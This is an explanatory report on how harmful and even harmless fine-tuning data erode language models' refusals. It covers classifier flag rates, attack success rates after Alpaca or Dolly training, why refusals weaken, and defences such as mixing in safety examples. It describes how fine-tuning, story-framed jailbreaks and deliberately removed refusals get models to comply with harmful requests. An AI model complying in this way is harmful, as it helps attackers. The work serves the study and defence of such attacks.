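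A small amount of harmful data in a large training set can still do damage. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that answers questions about images, and part of its training data comes from ShareGPT. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) reports that the original Llama Guard flagged 247 unsafe examples in this data, including explicit sexual material, insults to particular religions, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. The researchers thought the true number was probably higher.

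The researchers then removed the 247 examples and retrained the model. For the smaller of two versions, trained with LoRA, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful instructions fell from 10.6% to 6.0%. The rate for LLaVA's underlying language model was 3.3%, so removing the examples reversed more than half of the increase. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the rate fell only from 6.5% to 5.8%. The LoRA result is more relevant to customers of fine-tuning services, many of which use LoRA or something similar. In both cases the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning, either because Llama Guard had missed some harmful examples or because the harmless ones also made it less safe.

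### Toxic text and harmful compliance

Most dataset audits rely on classifiers built largely to find toxic text, which is insulting, obscene or explicit. Defence papers instead count harmful compliance, in which a model does something it should have refused to do. A villain's threats in a short story are toxic, but a model that writes them on request has usually done nothing wrong. A model that gives clear, courteous instructions for making a nerve agent has complied harmfully without using any toxic language.

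In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual. The other categories account for only about 0.7% of all user messages. Zhao and colleagues don't report the sexual share for answers, but if it was similar, about 0.6% of answers were flagged for something other than sex. In a file of 5,000 rows, that would be 30 rows, compared with 259 when sexual content is included.

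Some sexual content is harmful, and Microsoft's file check screens for it, so it may reject a customer's file of erotica. But training on erotica is not obviously a good model for training on bomb-making instructions, which is closer to the kind of harm the defence papers address.

Flag rates can also be too low. Zhao and colleagues report five categories from OpenAI's classifier: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers instructions for fraud, theft or hacking. OpenAI has since added an "illicit" category, but without it, an answer explaining how to shoplift could easily pass. Alpaca's flag rate of 0.02% is therefore good evidence that the dataset contains almost no abuse or pornography, but much weaker evidence that it contains no advice on committing crimes.

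A newer dataset, *sharetrawl*, comes closer to measuring how much ordinary data is harmful. As of September 2026, it extends ShareChat to about 244,000 publicly shared conversations on nine platforms. A cheap language model screens each conversation, and a stronger one scores the suspicious ones for harm and categorizes them. This process flagged 14,998 conversations, or 6.15%. Most of these, 12,564, are in the misinformation category. Only 1,099 are in the illicit category, 483 in cyber, and 326 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

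One conversation can be in several categories. The illicit, cyber and weapons categories together make up 0.45% of the total if the illicit category contains all the cyber and weapons conversations, and 0.78% if the three don't overlap. That is 23 to 39 rows in a file of 5,000. Adding every conversation flagged for self-harm or violence would raise the upper figure to 1.3%, or 65 rows.

This is probably the best public estimate of how often the kind of harm in attack research appears in ordinary chat logs, but it is rough. A language model labelled whole conversations, including the user's side, and no human has checked all the labels. The rate could be too high because people tend to share funny or outrageous conversations, or too low because they may be embarrassed to share the worst ones. But even the 1.3% figure is about an eighth of the 10% that researchers usually assume.

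### When most flags are wrong

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of what it flags, if harmful examples are rare enough. Let r be the classifier's recall, the proportion of harmful examples it catches, and q its false positive rate. The flag rate f is then

f = p × r + (1 − p) × q

Suppose a file of 5,000 examples contains 25 harmful ones (p = 0.5%), and the classifier catches 65% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 16 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones, for a flag rate of 2.3%. Someone who took that rate as the harmful share would overestimate it by a factor of more than four, even though the classifier missed nine of the 25 harmful examples.

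The recall in this example is realistic. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items on the benchmark in *Safety-Flag* (2026), and ShieldGemma, Google's equivalent, missed 50.2%. False positive rates depend heavily on the subject matter. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's classifier flagged 10.75% of the examples in a dataset based on Nvidia's HelpSteer, including a mild passage about the fear of death.

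Different classifiers can flag very different shares of the same data. In *sharetrawl*, Detoxify flagged 1.7% of two million turns, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of the same turns. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), which concerns image generators, four classifiers flagged between 1.2% and 12.8% of the same 7.94 million training images.

Part of the reason is that each classifier uses its own list of what is unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between two other safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's list gives a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property, which have little to do with whether a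 model will help someone build a weapon.

### Estimating what the classifiers missed

Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. At least one flagged 10.46%. Because the overlap is so small, both probably missed some toxic messages too.

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete counts. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count how many of those fish are marked. If half are, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

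Here the two classifiers take the place of the two catches. Detoxify flagged 3.73 of the 6.05 percentage points that OpenAI's classifier flagged, or about 62%. If Detoxify also caught 62% of all the toxic messages, then the 8.12% it flagged is 62% of the true total:

8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73 ≈ 13.2%

So about 13% of user messages would be toxic, including nearly 3% that neither classifier flagged. The same calculation for the chatbot's answers gives 3.91 × 5.18 / 2.50 = 8.1%, or 405 rows in a file of 5,000. That is much closer to the 500 that researchers assume.

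The method relies on several assumptions that don't hold here, including that all toxic messages are equally easy to catch. Both classifiers catch crude language more easily than veiled language, so they tend to catch the same messages. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The method also assumes that the two classifiers detect the same thing and that everything they flag is toxic. Detoxify scores insults, threats and obscenity, whereas most of the flags from OpenAI's classifier are for sexual content. This shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. False positives have the same effect, since the two classifiers will often make different mistakes. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. But if one percentage point of each classifier's solo flags were mistakes, the estimate for user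 messages would drop from 13.2% to 9.6%, which is less than the proportion that at least one classifier flagged.

We don't know which of these errors is larger, so the 13% could be too high or too low. Even a perfect version of the calculation would only measure how much text is toxic. Using it to argue that 10% is a realistic harmful share would mean treating every explicit story as equivalent to instructions for a crime.

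Human labels are a better check on what classifiers miss. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 prompts that real users had sent to the Vicuna demo, and judged 7.18% to be toxic and 1.78% to be jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's classifier at the time was right about 84.3% of the prompts it flagged, but it found only 11.7% of the toxic ones. So it would have flagged about 1% of the prompts, a seventh of the rate found by the human labellers.

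Multiplying other flag rates by seven would not reliably correct them, because the classifier's recall depends on its version and on the kind of toxicity in the data. For WildChat's user messages, it would give a toxic share of more than 40%, which is hard to believe. The classifier probably missed much less there, because WildChat has a great deal of explicit sexual content, which is easy to recognize. Correcting a flag rate requires labeling a sample of that dataset by hand.

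### How customers' files are likely to differ

None of these datasets is a customer's file. Customers' files are surely different, but for the most common uses they are probably cleaner. A company that wants a model to sort invoices or write database queries will upload thousands of invoices or queries, which leave little room for a harmful answer. For tasks like these, a rate near those of Alpaca and Dolly seems a reasonable guess, which would mean one or two harmful examples in 5,000 rows and none in most small files.

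Other kinds of file are harder to judge, and the bias doesn't always run in the same direction.

Company chat logs should usually be cleaner than WildChat's. A bank's customers, for example, have normally signed in under their own names and are asking about their accounts, and the chatbot is likely to refuse dangerous requests. But the way a company selects conversations to upload could raise the proportion of harmful ones. This could happen if it keeps the answers that users rated highly, because someone who asks for something forbidden is pleased to get it. Logs from a companionship or role-play app could be at least as explicit as WildChat's.

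Public logs may also be missing some of the worst material. Each release of *sharetrawl* excludes anything involving the sexual abuse of children, whereas a company's private logs may not have been screened for it.

Customer-support transcripts contain a lot of abuse, but most of it comes from the customers. The agents' replies are generally polite, so classifying whole transcripts will tend to overstate the harmful share.

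For more personal support, such as counselling, a flag rate can be almost meaningless. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2% of them, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that includes medical and financial guidance, and giving advice is a large part of a counsellor's work.

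The classifiers also missed most of the replies that really were bad. Kim and colleagues had people mark which of the therapists' replies were toxic or inappropriate. OpenAI's classifier found 9% of these, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard did better only because it flagged so much, and its accuracy, weighting good and bad replies equally, was 51%, barely better than chance. A medical or counselling company could therefore have very little harmful data despite a flag rate of 28%, or a serious problem despite a flag rate of 1%.

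Files of fiction will probably have high flag rates but a low share of harmful examples. Novels contain murder and sex, and a model that helps novelists has to write about both. About 62% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations involved writing help of some kind, so WildChat's flag rate may be a fair guide to the rate for files a publisher or game studio would upload. Some of the flagged stories will still be harmful, because asking for a story is a common way to get a model to say what it would otherwise refuse to say, as the Narotica prompt does.

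The gap between flag rate and harmful share is widest in data for training moderation systems. Zheng and colleagues built such a dataset from the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of five categories, 1,000 normal messages and 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT. Up to 56% of the examples therefore contain a flagged message, but the model learns to explain why the message breaks the rules, so the harmful share is close to zero. If a customer instead wanted a model that writes toxic messages, perhaps to test a filter, they could submit much the same text with the toxic messages as answers rather than prompts, and the harmful share could be close to 100%.

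Some public safety datasets have a very high share of harmful answers, and a well-meaning customer could upload one without realizing it. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF are collections of preferred and rejected answers for preference training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check the preferred answers, and the model rated 6.6% of them unsafe in HH-RLHF and 82.2% in PKU-SafeRLHF. In a file of 5,000 pairs, those rates would mean 330 and 4,110 unsafe preferred answers. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels mark the safer of two answers, even when both are harmful. A customer who used this data to make a model more cautious could therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests.

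## The view that harmless data is the larger danger

A customer's file can make a model less safe even if it contains no harmful examples. Since 2023, several research groups have fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and found that the models then complied with dangerous requests they used to refuse. If this effect is large, it hardly matters whether the harmful share is 10% or 0.1%, because most customers would make their models somewhat less safe even with a clean file.

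Researchers have reproduced the effect on several generations of models, but its size varies a great deal. Training on general instructions often makes a model comply with 10 to 30 more of every 100 harmful requests. Training on a narrow task usually makes little difference.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, the two cleanest datasets in the WildChat comparison. They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each run lasted one epoch, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

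They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
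| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 fully complied with about 105 of the 330 instructions (32%), up from 18 (5%). Openly harmful data has a far stronger effect per example, since 100 harmful examples raised the same model's rate to 91.8%, but training on Alpaca can raise compliance without anyone intending harm.

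Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories across both models and all the datasets. A modest average increase in harm can therefore hide a large increase in one category. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these four categories less thoroughly.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found a similar effect on toxic language. They trained six small chat models on Dolly with LoRA and measured how often the models produced hateful text. The rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8% for Gemma 2B and from 4.1% to 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also rose for two Phi models and a newer Gemma, but not for Llama 2 7B, which had been the most toxic of the six before this training.

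### Newer models, and the difference the task makes

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models that have 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 examples, and the team repeated each one with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training.

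Three of their datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming), contain general instructions. The other two cover narrow tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that each of five of the models complied with. The ranges cover different datasets and seeds.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After task data |
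|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

In one example, Llama 3.1 refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics instead.

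The split is less clear in the other three models, where some instruction runs raised compliance by less than 10 points and mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Still, across the seven models in the main experiment, 54 of 63 instruction runs raised compliance by at least 10 points, compared with 3 of 42 task runs.

A likely reason is that general instructions look much more like harmful requests than mathematics problems do. General instructions and harmful requests both ask for an explanation, a list or a plan, so a habit of answering one carries over to the other. A model that learns to work through sums in a fixed format learns little about how to respond to a question about robbing banks. *Mimicking User Data*, a 2024 conference paper on closed models, also treats well-defined tasks as a separate problem from instruction-following because the data has a different structure.

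Qwen3 32B lost less than Qwen3 8B, so larger models may hold up better. But 32 billion parameters is small by commercial standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on the largest models that providers let customers tune.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much greater damage from far less data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained two models on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, and measured attack success on the benchmark from the 2023 experiments. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

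| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

Hidden harmful examples are unlikely to explain the collapse after 100 examples. At Alpaca's flag rate of 0.02%, a random sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including a flagged answer.

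But training all the weights did a lot of other damage. Llama's knowledge score fell to 55.0% after 100 examples and was close to guessing after 5,000. A customer who tested that model at all would probably throw it away. The LoRA results are a better guide to what a fine-tuning service would produce. With LoRA, both models were slightly safer after 100 examples than before. After 5,000, Llama complied with nearly half the harmful requests but was almost as knowledgeable as before. This is more worrying because the customer would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

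### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

**Refusal depends on the first words.** A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and once it has written "I'm sorry", it usually goes on to refuse. Cao and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found safety training mainly changes how answers begin. If that is right, fine-tuning can undo safety training by changing only the first few words of an answer. An ordinary customer's file contains few or no refusals, so nearly every example trains the model to start helping straight away.

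Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing damaged models to begin their responses with a refusal phrase. These were Llama models given extra safety training and then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. The phrase cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained on about 10,000. The weights hadn't changed, so these models could evidently still refuse when their responses began with a refusal phrase.

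They also compared the scores that the model gives to possible first words:

m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

When m is positive, the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the safety-trained model, m became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so m stayed negative.

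Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference in m. That figure is less informative than it looks, because almost nothing happens after the final layer except the conversion of its state into words. Copying the state was therefore bound to restore most of the behaviour.

**Some gradients conflict with safety training.** An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the model's weights. On this account, some harmless examples happen to push against the changes that safety training made. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a small, identifiable part of a harmless dataset caused most of the damage. If so, a provider could solve the problem by removing those examples.

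Guo and colleagues checked whether this would be enough. They used two published methods to find the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least with safety, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on them, and compared the result with training on 100 random examples.

| Starting model | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, method 1 | 100 least conflicting, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
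| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples lowered attack success by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, but never below 52%. So conflict makes erosion worse but isn't necessary for it. This is what one would expect from Yi and colleagues' gradient measurements for SafeGrad, which showed essentially no conflict, on average, between a clean file and safety training.

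The test comes from the study's harshest setting, though, where even random examples do enormous damage. In He and colleagues' experiments, 100 random examples produced an attack success rate of only 13%. Conflict may account for more of the erosion when training is gentler.

A related explanation is that many small changes add up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. At each step they measured how far the model had moved towards a version trained on harmful data and towards a version with more safety training. It moved steadily towards the harmful version and hardly moved towards or away from the safer one.

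The model's safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving a basin, inside which small movements do little harm. A short training run might then be fairly safe, but Cao and colleagues found no such delay in the runs that ended with weaker refusals. After 25 of 200 steps, or 200 examples, harmful compliance had typically already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

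**The customer's data resembles the safety data.** Cao and colleagues also cite work by Lei Hsiung and colleagues, who link erosion to how similar the customer's data is to the data used for safety training. This fits the contrast between instructions and mathematics, because safety training consists largely of requests and replies in ordinary language. If they are right, the same file could be harmless to one provider's model and damaging to another's. The customer couldn't tell which, because providers don't usually publish their safety data.

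Fine-tuning erodes safety less when the answers resemble the model's own writing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. This caused much less erosion than training on the original answers, and one epoch on the Dolly questions made the model slightly safer. Most of the erosion therefore comes from learning to write answers unlike the model's own, rather than from training itself.

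Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues proposed this as a possible cause of the 2023 results. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the erosion of safety as a standard case of catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the old task and the customer's data as the new one.

If a model had forgotten which requests are harmful, its internal states should no longer distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues looked for this in November 2026 with linear probes, simple formulas that read a property from a model's internal numbers. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. They measured how well a probe separated the two kinds of request as

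d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

and then divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. A ratio of 1 means that the probe works as well as ever.

At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn, the median ratio was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened by at least 10 points and 0.87 in the rest. The internal states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and had moved furthest for the requests that the model answered.

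So the models still internally distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but were less likely to refuse the harmful ones. The evidence is a little weaker than the near-perfect ratios imply, because the two kinds of request came from different collections and the probes could partly rely on differences between the collections. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept 0.84 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request and 0.46 at the start of the answer. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

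This rules out the possibility that the model no longer recognizes harm, but it may still lose its tendency to refuse. That tendency is quick to restore. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

### Fine-tuned models on public hubs

Experiments show what can happen, but models people have fine-tuned and shared are closer to what customers make. Hugging Face, the largest public collection, hosts thousands of them.

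*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested 14 small Hugging Face models from two families on 15 benchmarks for safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. The average safety score was 4.9 points lower than the original chat model's in the Llama group and 0.7 points higher in the Qwen group.

The Llama average is misleading because it includes the raw Llama model, which had no chat or safety training and lost 17.5 points. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average, with a median loss of 2.0. One lost 14.2 points, and another gained 6.2.

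The four Qwen models varied even more. A coding model's safety score fell by 13.5 points, while a tool-calling model's rose by 18.5. The tool-calling model also refused many more harmless requests, so its higher score doesn't mean it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

These losses are much smaller than most in the instruction experiments, but the evidence is thin. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models by hand and deliberately included unsafe ones. The Llama model whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose lost only 1.9 points, so either the original 1-billion-parameter model didn't refuse very reliably or the score isn't very sensitive.

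Hawkins and colleagues also found community models hard to predict when they tested some of the most downloaded versions of their six chat models. A model's description is evidently a poor guide to its safety, since an "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic text for 10% of prompts, but a Gemma model with much the same purpose did so for only 0.8%. Two versions of Llama 3.1, tuned for Chinese and German, showed no clear difference in toxicity.

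Released reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, can be much less safe than ordinary chat models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to about 55% of prompts on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, compared with 11% to 22% for Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models. These are different models rather than the same ones before and after training, so reasoning data may not be the cause.

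### Noise in the safety scores

Some of the reported erosion could be measurement error. Fraser and colleagues investigated this in June 2025 using 150 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, repeated each run with five seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word.

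The scores varied a good deal. In the worst case, otherwise identical Llama models complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly, a difference of about 40 requests. The same model also gave different results on repeated tests. A higher temperature made the Llama models look less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Yet harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. The noise can reverse the ranking of two similar defences, but it is too small to account for a rise of 20 or 30 points. Cao and colleagues found the same with newer models. Changing the seed typically shifted harmful compliance by 5 points and occasionally by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds raised compliance by more than 10 points and others didn't. A provider that tests a single run could therefore pass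 a recipe that would fail with another seed.

A more serious problem is that automatic judges can label nonsense replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of these models then answered dangerous requests with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no useful help for committing a crime. Part of the measured loss of safety after fine-tuning on narrow tasks therefore comes from errors in judging the replies.

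This mistake is less likely in Cao and colleagues' results, because their judges had a separate label for incoherent text. In 98.7% of the LoRA cases, two judges from different model families agreed on whether the answer complied.

Compliance rates can also overstate harm. Fraser and colleagues found replies that technically fulfilled a request for hate speech but were essentially harmless. But in the Mistral model they examined, replies to such requests also became more toxic after fine-tuning, some of them extremely toxic.

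### Whether the training settings are to blame

Qi and colleagues noticed in 2023 that careless training settings made the erosion of safety worse. Llama generally became more harmful when they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, or used smaller batches. Training for more epochs didn't necessarily have that effect. According to Guo and colleagues, Minseon Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that aggressive settings play a large part in the damage.

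Vishnubhotla and colleagues think researchers should choose settings as a customer would, by how well the model performs the task. They trained four models on four tasks with checkable answers, using several LoRA configurations, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety usually fell in the first epoch or two and then recovered. The last epoch generally gave the best accuracy, so a customer would probably keep that version. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer.

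This is the best reply to the claim that any fine-tuning is dangerous, but it applies mostly to narrow tasks. Alpaca has no correct answers to optimize for, so a customer who wants a better general assistant can't choose the settings by task accuracy.

Choosing training settings for accuracy can also worsen safety erosion. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate made erosion much worse in all three models on most tasks. It also generally gave better accuracy, so a customer looking for the best result would tend to pick the more dangerous setting.

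The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared epochs and LoRA configurations, not learning rates. A low learning rate doesn't protect every model. Mistral 7B already complied with 65.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark before fine-tuning, and it became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

The damage from harmless data also depends on the model's original safety training. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 clean mathematics problems and measured an attack success rate of 66.0%. Nguyen and colleagues' undefended version of the same model gave harmful replies to only about 2% of requests after clean mathematics training. The two tests used different benchmarks and amounts of data, but Alssum and colleagues had also started from the base model and given it only 10,000 safety examples. A commercial model with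 far more safety training should be harder to damage.

On a commercial service, the provider makes many of these choices. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could change only the number of epochs. A provider can therefore limit the erosion of safety for every customer by choosing cautious defaults, though this lowers task performance somewhat.

### Mixing in safety examples

Adding some harmful requests with refusals to the customer's file helps, but how much depends on the examples. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, which was still about four times the original 5.5%, and adding more examples did not steadily lower it.

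Alssum and colleagues got much better results by borrowing methods from research on forgetting. In the one that worked best overall, called dark experience replay, the provider keeps a small set of safety examples along with the scores z that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimizes

L = L_customer + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where L_customer is the usual loss on the customer's data, f(x) is the model's current scores for a stored request x, and λ sets the importance of safety. The second term grows if the model's reactions to harmful requests drift away from what they were. The model therefore rehearses its old behaviour in detail instead of just seeing the right answer.

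With safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data, attack success fell from 66.0% to 0.5% on the mathematics task and from 46.4% to 0.5% on a programming task. The model's accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%.

Over-refusal may be the larger problem. In runs where the mathematics file also contained 10% harmful data, the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model.

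A provider is well placed to use this method because it has the original safety data and model. A customer would have to rely on public safety datasets, which are less dependable. Zhang and colleagues added random samples from three such datasets and found that the effect ranged from a large improvement to a slight worsening, depending on the model and task.

They had more success with examples that addressed a model's weaknesses. Teaching a model to refuse requests it already refuses adds little, so their method selects requests where the model's current answer is furthest from a proper refusal. With safety examples chosen this way and equal to 1% of the task data, the average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B across seven tasks was 13.7%, compared with 59.2% when the same number were chosen at random.

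The format of the safety examples also matters. *Mimicking User Data* recommends writing them in the style of the customer's own data and reports that this restores safety better than the alternatives tested, with similar task performance. If the customer's file consists of multiple-choice questions, for example, a model may learn that a refusal written as ordinary conversation belongs to a different situation.

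Another option is to remove the riskiest harmless examples. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models trained on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples in a dataset were safer than before fine-tuning. This may suit someone choosing from a large public dataset, but a customer with 50 carefully written examples can't spare many.

### How much erosion remains

For general instruction data, the best estimate of the increase is still substantial after allowing for noise and faulty judges. Cao and colleagues repeated their runs, separated nonsense from compliance and used LoRA. They found median increases of 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Their learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, the higher of the two that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a service that used a lower rate would probably see smaller increases. For narrow tasks on a well-trained model, the increase is usually no more than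 a few points and often zero.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, if done well, can remove most of the remaining loss of safety, at least in models of this size. Without it, a customer who fine-tunes on varied, open-ended conversations should expect some loss of safety, while one who fine-tunes a model to sort invoices probably shouldn't. An example that the model could have written itself is less likely to do harm than one in a very different style.

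Whether harmless data is the larger danger also depends on what it is compared with. Alssum and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on clean files and on files with a harmful share of 10%:

| Task | Attack success, clean file | Attack success, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Film-review sentiment | 6.2% | 78.3% |

When the model was trained on film reviews, the harmful examples caused nearly all the damage. With mathematics, the model was already so unsafe after training on clean data that the harmful examples added only about 11 points. A researcher who tested only the contaminated mathematics file could easily blame the harmful examples for damage caused by the mathematics data.

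Clean files could do more total damage across a service because there are so many of them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 customers upload contaminated files that each raise harmful compliance by 80 points, and that 200 others upload clean instruction data that each raise it by 20. The increases would total 800 points from the contaminated files and 4,000 from the clean ones.

But an attacker will use the damaged model to get dangerous answers, whereas an honest company's model may never receive a dangerous request. Weaker refusals hardly matter if the company's model runs inside an accounting system. They matter much more in a public chatbot, where strangers can type anything and the company may not know that its harmless training file made the chatbot easier to misuse.

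## What providers' checks reveal about the files customers upload

Providers are much better placed than researchers to find out what customers upload. A check that scans every example in a file produces a flag rate for that file, so a provider could quickly calculate the figure that researchers try to estimate from chat logs and public datasets. The providers' documentation covers some of their rules, but not the share of examples they flag, files they reject or models they block.

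Support forums and shared models offer weaker public evidence. Customers complain on the forums when a provider rejects their files, which suggests that the checks stop some honest work. People also share models whose refusals they have deliberately removed, which shows that many people want a model that doesn't refuse. Neither source measures how much of the uploaded data is harmful.

### What each provider documents

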